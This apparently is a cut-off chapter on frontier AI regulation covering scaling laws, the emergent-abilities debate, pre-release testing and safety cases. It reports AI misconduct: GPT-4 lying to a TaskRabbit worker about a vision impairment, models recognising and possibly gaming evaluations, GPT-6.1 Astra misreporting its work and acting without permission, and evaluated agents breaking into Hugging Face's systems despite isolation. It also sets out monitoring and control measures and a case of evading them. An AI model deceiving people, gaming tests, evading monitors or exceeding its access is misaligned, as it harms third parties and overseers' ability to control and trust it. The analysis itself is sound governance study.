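The word "model" in "frontier model" is also unclear. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and examined more than 80 official and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. Many of these definitions did not clearly distinguish models from systems. They propose defining a model as the trained parameters and their architecture, and a system as a model plus other components, such as the user interface.

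The difference between a model and a system can decide who is responsible for harm. In a Chinese case over AlienChat, a chatbot application that had produced obscene material, the court blamed the application's developers rather than the underlying model's developer, because components they had added brought out the behaviour. The difference could also leave a gap in a law on frontier models. Under the definitions that Sun and colleagues propose, a company that connects an old model to a web browser and a set of programming tools has built a new system around the same model. If the law required tests only for new models, the company would not have to test this one again, even if the tools let it do things it could not do when first released.

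## Unpredictable capabilities as an argument for testing

It would be easier to regulate models by how dangerous they are if developers could tell from their plans what a model would be able to do. According to *Frontier AI Regulation*, they often can't, which it calls the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem". The argument from this problem to compulsory testing has four premises:

1. Nobody can predict some abilities of larger models from the performance of smaller ones.
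2. Some of those abilities could be dangerous.
3. Testing can find them in time.
4. Developers will not test enough unless somebody makes them.

The first two premises are about the models themselves, and they have to hold for the same abilities. Suppose the ability to unscramble words appeared suddenly in larger models, while knowledge of nerve agents improved steadily with model size. Some abilities would then be unpredictable and others dangerous, but developers could forecast the dangerous ones.

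### Scaling laws

The average performance of language models is very predictable. During training, a model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its *loss* on a token, which measures its error, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 2.30 if that probability was 10 percent, 0.69 if it was 50 percent, and zero if it was 100 percent. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text.

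Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They found that the loss L of a model with N parameters and plenty of data is close to

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling N therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.95, however large the model already is. A loss of 2.30 would fall to about 2.18, which is like giving the right token a probability of 11 percent instead of 10. Using ten times as much compute, divided well between a larger model and more data, lowers the loss by about 11 percent. Such relationships are called scaling laws.

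According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), developers still rely on a 2022 version of the scaling laws, which adds a constant that neither more parameters nor more data can reduce. Researchers do not agree on why the laws hold. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) discusses the popular suggestion that they come from similar regularities in language, such as the way a few words account for most of any text. Without an accepted explanation, the main reason to expect the trend to continue is that it has so far.

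Scaling laws let a company estimate the loss of an expensive model before paying to train it. But the company can't tell from a loss of 2.18 whether the model can add two numbers or find a flaw in a web browser.

### Jumps on particular tasks

In February 2022, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that smooth progress on average can hide abrupt progress on particular tasks. They compared this to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than the average for a season. The first three rows of the table show examples they took from earlier papers.

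| Task | Models | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three-digit numbers | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Under 1% right below 6 billion parameters; 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
| MMLU exam questions (guessing gives 25%) | Gopher (DeepMind) | Under 30% below 6 billion | 60% at 280 billion |
| Writing programs that solve a given problem | A Google family | 6% at 68 billion | 13% at 138 billion |
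| Word in Context | GPT-3, Chinchilla (DeepMind), PaLM (Google) | No better than guessing at about 5 × 10²³ FLOP | Better than guessing at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The programming result is the least impressive, but models had improved very little over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

The last row comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a survey that Jason Wei and fifteen co-authors published in June 2022. They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They looked for tasks on which models score about as well as guessing until they reach a certain size, and clearly better after that. They showed eight such tasks, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, using results from five families of models. Each prompt contained at most a few examples of the task. Some of the GPT-3 and Gopher results were also used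 by Ganguli and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. When GPT-3 failed at it, OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested a different kind of model. Google later succeeded with PaLM, mostly by making the same kind of model larger. Experts who knew GPT-3 as well as anyone had therefore misjudged what a larger model could do.

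Results from small models are sometimes even misleading about larger ones. Researchers at Google found that fine-tuning a model on written instructions made it worse at new tasks if it had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but better if it had about 68 billion. A company that tried this method only on small models would have dropped it. However, other researchers soon got a similar improvement from a model with 11 billion parameters and a different design, so the size at which an ability appears is not fixed. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters also did better than guessing on 14 tasks at which the much larger GPT-3 had failed, perhaps because Google had used better data.

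### Can the choice of metric create a jump?

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, published in April 2023 by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo of Stanford University, argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. If a correct answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

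| Chance that each token is right (p) | Average tokens right out of ten | Answers fully right (p¹⁰) | Fully right answers expected in a test of 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% | 21 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% | 70 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% | 181 |

The second column rises gradually, while the third stays near zero and then rises sharply. The size of the test matters too. The weakest model in the table has about an 82 percent chance of getting all 200 questions wrong, so a tester would probably conclude that it couldn't do the task at all, even though it gets half the tokens right.

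Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that errors are not really independent, but the simple model that assumes they are fits GPT-3's arithmetic fairly well. They gave GPT-3 models two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions. Performance jumped with model size when they counted only perfect answers, but the same outputs improved smoothly when they counted how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They could use only four sizes of GPT-3, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the second largest, so steady improvement between those two would also have looked like a jump.

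The same reasoning applies to the three-digit additions in the first table. If each answer has three digits and errors are independent, scores of 1, 8 and 80 percent correspond to getting about 22, 43 and 93 percent of the digits right. That is still fast progress, but it looks much less like an ability appearing suddenly.

Wei and his co-authors had anticipated part of this objection in 2022. They found that loss on six of the tasks was already improving in small models whose scores were flat. But they noted that a lack of partial credit could not explain jumps on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring also has a sharp cutoff. If a model's probability for the correct option rises from 30 to 40 percent while the most likely wrong option falls from 45 to 35, the score on that question goes from zero to one.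 They also found that more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under two scoring rules. One gave credit only for an exact match and the other only for choosing the correct option. When they rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities, the jumps they examined disappeared.

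In "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?", Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo deliberately produced apparent jumps in ability by changing how they scored results. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten characters, and accuracy rose steadily with network size. When they gave credit only if a network classified several images in a row correctly, the ability seemed to emerge suddenly.

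The paper states that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but that language models may still have real ones. According to an article by Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, Schaeffer went further and suggested that people could perhaps set this worry aside.

Later studies found jumps that a change of scoring does not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and others, tested models at intermediate points in training on MMLU and a second set of exam questions. Accuracy, the Brier score and the probability of the correct answer all began to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain level. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a model cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, whatever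 the scoring method. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including the length of the words a model produces.

These results make it unlikely that every jump is an artefact, but they come from small models, artificial tasks or exam questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reasonably suggests that a claim of emergence deserves more trust if it holds across different metrics, prompts and selections of test questions, and if somebody can identify a mechanism.

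### Smooth in hindsight

*Frontier AI Regulation* replies to Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo in an appendix. It first argues that people often care about sharp cutoffs. A passenger in a self-driving car wants to know how often such cars crash, and an engineer wants the exact answer to a calculation. The same applies to misuse, because a cyberattack that fails at the ninth of ten steps may do no harm.

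The second point is more important for prediction, because even if some smooth measure would have predicted the jump, a forecaster has to choose that measure beforehand. Suppose the correct answer to a division problem is 21. One model answers 22, and another answers 336 because it multiplied instead of dividing. The first answer is numerically closer, but the second model may understand more of the problem. Different ways of giving partial credit would lead to different forecasts, and it may become clear only afterwards which forecast was right.

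A later paper by the three Stanford researchers and six others, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), supports this reply. The researchers studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured, for each question, how closely a model's performance followed its training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, they first measured performance as the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written. This had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions. When they compared the correct answer only with the other available options, as a multiple-choice test does, that share fell to 40 percent. Using the Brier score did not restore the lost predictability, and ordinary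 accuracy was even less predictable.

The wrong options make the score hard to predict. Suppose that a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2 percent and one wrong option 1 percent, and that the rest goes to text that isn't an option. A larger model gives them 4 and 5 percent. The probability of the correct answer has doubled, as a forecaster might have expected, but the small model gets the question right and the larger one gets it wrong. To predict the score, the forecaster would also have to predict the probability of each wrong option.

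The objection about metrics therefore weakens the first premise but does not refute it. Some apparent jumps in capability are probably not real, but a company about to train a larger model may still be unable to predict how well it will do on a particular task. However, the largest models in the 2024 study had only 13 billion parameters, so its figures may not apply to today's leading models.

Forecasts have improved in favourable conditions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which accuracy often followed a simple power law in training compute when researchers controlled the rest of the training recipe. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues also mention evidence that averages over dozens of benchmarks are easier to predict than single tasks. An average is less useful to somebody worried about one dangerous ability. In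 January 2026, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* still described reliably predicting performance on particular tasks as a challenge, and cited a sceptical 2025 paper by Lourie, Hu and Cho.

*Frontier AI Regulation* allows for some prediction of capabilities. It suggests that developers experiment on small versions of future models first and avoid large jumps in capability between generations. Developers can follow the second suggestion without understanding emergence. Training a model only twice as large as the last one leaves less room for surprises than training one 26 times as large, though the company also has to pay for more models along the way.

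### Abilities gained after training

Even a perfect forecast of a newly trained model's capabilities would not settle what people can do with it later, because they can improve it after training. According to *Frontier AI Regulation*, users can do this by giving the model a search engine, asking it to reason step by step, fine-tuning it on data for one task, building it into a larger program, or having another model search for better prompts.

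Since then, developers have built step-by-step reasoning into their models. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) has a section on these reasoning models. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and the models can search through possible solutions while working on a problem. The same model can produce a better answer if it uses more computation at this stage.

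A model's ability therefore depends partly on the user's budget. Suppose a model finds a flaw in a piece of software in 5 percent of its attempts, and the user can easily check whether a flaw is real. If the attempts are independent, fifty of them have about a 92 percent chance of finding at least one flaw. A tester who allowed only one attempt would find nothing 95 percent of the time.

Training after the main run also weakens the link between size and ability. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which OpenAI had adapted with human feedback, to those of much larger models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* reports large differences in ability between models trained with similar amounts of compute, because later training can draw out abilities that a model already had. A forecast based on compute alone would miss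 these differences.

The 2023 argument for testing was mostly about scale. But these later gains may be the better reason to test models, and to retest older ones, because they do not depend on who is right about emergence.

### From surprising to dangerous

None of the eight tasks in the 2022 survey was dangerous. Ganguli and colleagues described their examples of sudden progress as "relatively anodyne". They inferred that harmful abilities could appear just as suddenly, and Wei and his co-authors made a similar inference about future models that might deceive people or help produce harmful content.

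This is plausible because dangerous abilities often consist of ordinary ones. A model that learns to write working programs also gets better at writing malware, even if nobody trains it on crime, and the training process has no way to separate the two skills. If programming ability can improve suddenly, so can some kinds of hacking, unless the attacker lacks other skills they require.

The harms that researchers had measured by 2022 mostly grew steadily. Ganguli and colleagues found that larger models produced more toxic text, meaning rude or disrespectful language, and that the increase was smooth, so a developer could have forecast it.

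In an experiment on criminal justice, the researchers gave language models short descriptions of defendants in Florida and asked whether each person would commit another crime. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 percent of the time. COMPAS, an algorithm that produces risk scores for defendants, was right 66 percent of the time. Among people who did not reoffend, the model wrongly predicted a new crime 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones when the description mentioned race, and 1.5 times as often when it didn't. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92. The researchers thought that nobody should use language models for this purpose. No one had built the model to predict reoffending, but it did so about as poorly as COMPAS.

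Accuracy in this experiment rose with model size without a sudden jump, so the experiment is weak evidence for emergence. It is better evidence that a developer may have a model with a harmful ability and not know it, because nobody has asked the right question. That could happen even if every ability improved smoothly with size.

OpenAI's 2026 cyber ratings only partly support the second premise. They are good evidence that general-purpose models can be dangerous, but seven months passed between the first "High" rating and the first "Critical" one, so the danger was visibly growing. A company that sees an ability improve from one model to the next has some warning, even if it can't predict the month when the ability will become serious.

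The work of Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo is useful to testers here. An evaluator who records only whether a model completes a ten-step attack would see success rates of 0.1, 11 and 35 percent for the first three models in the second table. An evaluator who recorded whether each step succeeded would see rates of 50, 80 and 90 percent, and could warn others as early as the first model.

### Older fears and newer evidence

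People had worried about sudden gains in machine intelligence long before GPT-3. Wilson's 2013 treaty proposal responded partly to the fear of a self-improving machine. The idea of emergence is older still. Wei and his co-authors took their broad definition of it from the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt and traced it to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. They also cited a 1987 paper by Huberman and Hogg on phase transitions, which are dramatic changes in a system's overall behaviour that smaller versions would not have revealed.

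Language models supplied measurable examples of jumps in capability. They also changed the likely cause of a jump. In Wilson's scenario, the machine improves itself, perhaps at a time nobody has chosen. In the 2022 cases, a company decides to train a larger model and knows when training has finished, so a regulator can plan a test around that date.

But this evidence was not new in 2023. OpenAI published the GPT-3 addition results in 2020, and the papers by Ganguli and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues both appeared before ChatGPT. Ganguli and colleagues had also proposed policies, such as giving universities and governments the computing power to study large models. *Frontier AI Regulation* thanks a co-author of each paper, Jack Clark and Rishi Bommasani respectively, for feedback. The argument was therefore new to proposals for international institutions but not to AI governance. It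 was a response mainly to the large language models of 2020 to 2022 rather than to ChatGPT.

### Testing for the unexpected

Unpredictable capabilities are a reason to test new models, but they also mean that nobody knows in advance which tests to run. A test of whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent, for example, will not show whether it is very good at blackmail.

Capabilities can surprise researchers in two ways. Researchers already had a test for three-digit addition and were surprised only by when models passed it. A fixed set of tests handles this kind of surprise well, because testers can give every new model the same questions. With the predictions about defendants, the surprise was that anyone thought to ask a model for them. Fixed tests are of little use for such capabilities until someone has thought to test for them.

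Nearly all the evidence for emergence concerns the first kind. Wei and his co-authors could see jumps on BIG-Bench because contributors had already written its tasks. If nobody had written a task for an ability, it could not appear on their charts, whether it arrived suddenly or gradually. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how many unknown abilities a model has.

*Frontier AI Regulation* acknowledges that people can hardly test for everything a foundation model might do well, and notes that developers have learned a great deal by first releasing models to some users and watching what those users do. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found that they could get the game to discuss any subject, which gave them access to much more of GPT-3 than the game needed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that some abilities come to light only after a company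 releases a model to a million people.

If Amodei is right, testing before release cannot be enough, because a laboratory does not have a million testers. Developers can invite outside experts to explore a model without a script, and they can release it in stages, but a staged release exposes some of the public to whatever the tests missed. That risk is reasonable when people are likely to discover only rude language or a strange malfunction, but a staged release is a poor way to find out whether a model can design a pathogen, especially if the company has published the weights and cannot take back the copies.

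## Testing models before release

A developer that agrees to test its models still has to decide what to look for, how hard to look, and what to do with the result. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) set out a method for making these decisions. Seven of its 21 authors also worked on *Frontier AI Regulation*, which included similar tests in its proposed safety standards two months later.

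### From a list of dangers to a decision

The method has four steps:

1. Testers choose the dangerous capabilities. Shevlane and colleagues list nine: cyberattacks, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, building other AI systems, awareness of its own situation, and self-proliferation, which means escaping from its computer and paying for new ones to run on.
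2. They draw out the model's best performance, for instance by rewriting the prompts, fine-tuning the model or giving it tools.
3. They compare the result with a limit.
4. The developer or a regulator uses the comparison to decide whether to continue training, whether to release the model, and which safeguards it needs.

A regulator might require extra safeguards for any model that can solve more than 30 of 100 hacking exercises. A new model might solve 12 with plain prompts, 25 with programming tools, and 41 after fine-tuning. A tester who used only plain prompts would place the model well below the limit, although a determined criminal with access to the weights could fine-tune it to exceed the limit. For the same reason, Shevlane and colleagues want tests at several points in development. A finished chatbot may refuse to help with an attack that the model could carry out before its safety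 training.

Their rule of thumb, which sets no numerical limits on capabilities, is to treat a model as highly dangerous if it would be capable of extreme harm, assuming somebody misuses it or it pursues harmful aims itself. Extreme harm could mean tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Frontier AI Regulation* adds a comparison with what people could do without the model.

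Shevlane and colleagues also want to test whether a model tends to use its capabilities harmfully. They call this alignment evaluation and expect it to be harder. If a model writes that it does not object to being shut down, that is poor evidence of what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent the shutdown.

Testing relies on the developer's own staff, who know the model best, as well as on outside researchers and independent auditors. Under the standards in *Frontier AI Regulation*, outsiders would need experience with advanced models, access close to what a user would have, and enough time and money. Without these, their tests could be shallow and give false reassurance.

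### Certification and audits before 2023

Since at least 2016, lawyers had been proposing that AI systems be checked before they are sold. That year Matthew Scherer, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposed an American agency to certify AI systems as safe. Companies could still sell uncertified systems, but anyone harmed by one could win damages without proving negligence. Sellers of certified systems would face more limited liability. Scherer also wanted rules that let developers test uncertified systems in secure environments.

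Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) proposed an agency that would keep certain complex and dangerous algorithms off the market until their developers showed that they were safe and effective. The US Food and Drug Administration applies the same rule to new drugs.

The European Commission's 2021 draft AI Act relied on conformity assessment, a check that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale. The provider of a program that ranks job applicants, for example, would have had to check its data, accuracy and arrangements for human oversight. For most high-risk uses, the draft let the provider do this without an outside inspector.

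These checks suit a product with a stated purpose. Someone testing a program that ranks applicants knows what it should do and can look for ways it might fail, such as rejecting qualified women. A large language model has no single purpose. A company might sell one as a homework helper, and a customer might use the same model to look for flaws in a bank's software. Shevlane and colleagues similarly argued, in discussing the draft AI Act, that a model with dangerous enough capabilities could pose risks even in a setting that seems harmless. Testers therefore also have to examine the model itself, including for abilities nobody meant to give it.

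Some developers had begun to do this before 2023. In February 2019 OpenAI published only the smallest version of GPT-2, because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions over the next nine months while outside researchers studied them, and published the full model in November, reporting no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI based these decisions on what other people might do with a general model, but it had no fixed tests or limits.

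In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and many others asked how outsiders could check AI developers' claims about their systems. They recommended independent audits, rewards for people who find safety problems, and red teams, which look for flaws by thinking like an attacker. A red team can look for flaws that no one has listed in advance, so this part of the method is older than the 2023 proposals. Avin later co-wrote *Model evaluation for extreme risks*.

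| Proposal | What the tester examines | What the tester looks for | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scherer, 2016 | An AI system for sale | Whether it is safe | Less liability if certified |
| Tutt, 2017 | A complex or dangerous algorithm | Whether it is safe and effective | No sale without approval |
| Brundage, Avin and others, 2020 | A developer's systems and claims | Flaws of any kind | Left largely to developers |
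| Draft AI Act, 2021 | A system for a listed high-risk use | Whether it meets legal requirements for that use | No sale without conformity |
| Shevlane and colleagues, 2023 | A general-purpose model | Abilities that could cause extreme harm, and a tendency to use them | Delay training, or restrict or cancel release |

The 2023 testing method combined the practice of deciding before sale whether to allow a product, which came from product regulation, with the open-ended search used by red teams. It directed both at abilities that could cause a catastrophe. The method was much newer to proposals for international institutions, where the closest earlier idea was probably Wilson's 2013 call for superintelligent weapons systems to have an approved failsafe.

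### The tests of GPT-4

Outsiders had tested a leading model for several of these dangers before Shevlane and colleagues published their method. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting outside experts the same month. More than 50 experts contributed, from fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law and education. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists 41 testers and notes that they do not necessarily endorse OpenAI's plans for releasing the model. One of the testers, Noam Kolt, also co-wrote both of the 2023 papers.

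| Subject | What testers tried | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Researching the same questions with GPT-4 and with search engines | GPT-4 sometimes saved several hours, but its answers were often vague or wrong; testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting flaws in software | It could explain some flaws in short programs but was poor at exploiting them |
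| Phishing | Choosing targets and writing messages | It was poor at listing targets but wrote realistic messages when given background on one |
| Autonomy | Copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown | It was "ineffective" in preliminary tests |

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, ran the autonomy tests. In one task, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, for help with a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should make up an excuse, then told the worker it had a vision impairment. The worker gave it the answer. This shows that GPT-4 could deceive someone in a short exchange, though it could not do most of what it would have needed to keep running on its own.

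ARC had several early versions of GPT-4, but OpenAI did not let it fine-tune them or test the version that went on sale. The final version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, two areas where weaknesses had held the earlier versions back. OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would have to fine-tune and test the final model before anyone could judge these abilities reliably, but it released GPT-4 before ARC had done so.

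Judged by the method of Shevlane and colleagues, the testers chose sensible dangers to test for but could only partly draw out the model's best performance. The system card also set no limit that would have stopped the release. The testing was not an audit, and Beth Barnes, who led ARC's evaluations team (now called METR), later wrote that the team had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

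Another weakness was that most testers had ties to English-speaking Western countries, which OpenAI thought had probably influenced the risks they looked for. For GPT-4o, released the following year, the company recruited more than 100 testers from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages between them, according to the *GPT-4o System Card*.

The 2023 proposals could draw on experience from the GPT-4 tests, where testers looked for dangerous abilities in a real general-purpose model. The lawyers of 2016 had no such experience. The tests showed that outsiders could do this work in a few months. But GPT-4 mostly failed at the dangerous tasks, so the tests did not show that testers would recognise a dangerous model in time.

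### Why a clean result can be wrong

Finding a dangerous ability in a test shows that the model has it, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one of every 10,000 attempts. A tester who makes 300 attempts has about a 97 percent chance of seeing no dangerous answer. If a million users then each make the same kind of request once, about 100 will get dangerous help.

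A passing test result can also become outdated as users find better prompts and tools, which is one reason Shevlane and colleagues want evaluation to continue after release.

A newer problem is that models can recognise tests. In one experimental OpenAI training run in 2025, the rate at which the model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. Tests will understate bad behaviour if a model behaves better when it recognises them. For example, a model might break a rule in 5 percent of ordinary tasks but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 20.6 percent of the tests, testers will measure a rate of about 4 percent, which is close to the real rate. If it recognises 90 percent, they will measure 0.5 percent, a tenth of the real rate.

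The 2025 figure does not show that the model behaved better in tests, and one experimental run may not be typical. But Shevlane and colleagues had already warned in 2023 that a model aware of its situation could deliberately behave well during an evaluation. They also warned about training models to pass tests, which they compared to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Keeping some tests secret helps prevent such training, but it does not help if a model can recognise a test it has never seen.

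One response is to presume that a model is dangerous before the tests are finished. Since at least December 2025, OpenAI has been planning as though each new model could pose a "High" risk, according to Coulton's (2025) report for Bloomberg. This approach makes a false negative less harmful, but the developer has to pay for safeguards that some models may not need.

Tests can still stop a bad release. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal test results. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and it sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. Shevlane and colleagues had expected behavioural problems like these to be the hardest to test for. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra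 less than a month earlier, so it already had a strong product on sale. The company's rules would have faced a harder test if GPT-6.1 Astra had been its only product able to compete with a rival's.

### Harm before release

Testing a model before release protects the public only if the model cannot do serious harm before it is released. In July 2026, during an evaluation of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the model involved as unreleased. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of about 1,200 agents joined the attack, although the agents were supposed to be isolated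 from each other. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that the agents it had been evaluating were probably responsible.

On 20 September another OpenAI model got limited access to the internet during training, and IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. A rule about releases would not yet have applied to this model. In both cases, a company could have followed such a rule and still caused the incident.

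By 2026, two concerns raised in earlier papers were no longer hypothetical. Shevlane and colleagues had foreseen this kind of accident, warning that a badly run test of whether a model could spread by itself might cause it to spread. They wanted tight control of models' access to networks. *Frontier AI Regulation* also argued that the line between development and deployment is blurred, because companies use models internally and show them to paid testers before a wide release.

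It is difficult to make a test both realistic and safe. To find out how well a model can hack, a tester has to give it tools and something to attack, and may have to undo the training that makes it refuse. As the test becomes more realistic, the tester relies more on the barriers around it. A completely sealed environment is safer, but the tester may then underestimate what the model could do with internet access.

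After the July incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also extended its monitoring of models that use tools. It aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a possible problem, and staff would then have to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computation it covers. By November, OpenAI could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, IT之家 reports, so most of any delay would probably come from noticing a problem and deciding what to do.

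AI developers had to extend rules written for releases to cover unreleased models. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model rated "High" needed adequate safeguards before deployment, while one rated "Critical" needed them during development too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with laws in California and the European Union, applies to models it has deployed externally but only "in some cases" to internal ones. METR's comparison of company policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows that developers typically plan to test during training as well as before and after release. Testing during training can lead a developer to pause, but it does not contain the model while the test runs.

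### Safety cases before training continues

In 2026 some attention moved from tests to safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where accidents can be catastrophic have long used them. The operator has to explain why the evidence is good enough, so a list of passed tests is not enough. For an AI model, the argument might be that the model lacks a dangerous ability, or that it has the ability but several barriers prevent the model from using it.

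On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applied the idea well before release, proposing that developers complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a later stage of training. OpenAI said it was working towards full safety cases, since it doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

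The documentation would cover how the developer trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would also track whether models recognise tests and set levels at which this would block further progress. Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the review:

- A colleague writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to answer it.
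- Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any of them can veto the run.
- If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
- Auditors get enough access to check the case, and the company publishes its findings after investigating a serious incident.

Requiring the developer to justify continuing is stricter than testing a finished model. It also avoids some of the problems with clean test results, because reviewers can ask what would happen if the tests were wrong. However, everyone with a veto works for the company and may suffer if it falls behind its rivals. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues suggested that a risky training run might eventually need approval from an outside auditor or regulator. Under OpenAI's guidelines, auditors get access, but the company still makes the decision.

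Outsiders can at least examine a company's safeguards. In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get around some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and found several new weaknesses. In 2022 ARC had tested what GPT-4 could do, while the METR employee tested whether Anthropic would notice and stop a model that misbehaved.

The September guidelines covered only training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before it reaches the public. It also argues that developers should train frontier models without live internet access for now. Release is therefore one of several points where the company has to make a decision, but it remains an important one for misuse because it gives strangers access to the model.

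OpenAI wanted other companies to adopt common limits as well. On 30 November it proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first limit would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested measuring how advanced a model is with perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the model's average loss, so a loss of 2.30 gives a perplexity of about 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better predictions.

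Perplexity would be easier to track during training than a model's ability to build a weapon, but it is a poor common measure on its own. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders could not verify the figures OpenAI published, and its proposal did not specify how anyone would enforce the limits.

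International rules would face the same difficulty. In September OpenAI had called for international standards on what counts as good safety evidence, as Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports. Shared standards would help an inspector judge a safety case once a company had submitted one. But a training run, unlike a model's release, happens in private, so an international body that wanted to require safety cases before training would first have to find out which runs companies were planning and decide which were large or risky enough to need one.

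## Thresholds of training compute

Many rules since 2023 use a *compute threshold*, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer.

### Estimating the size of a run

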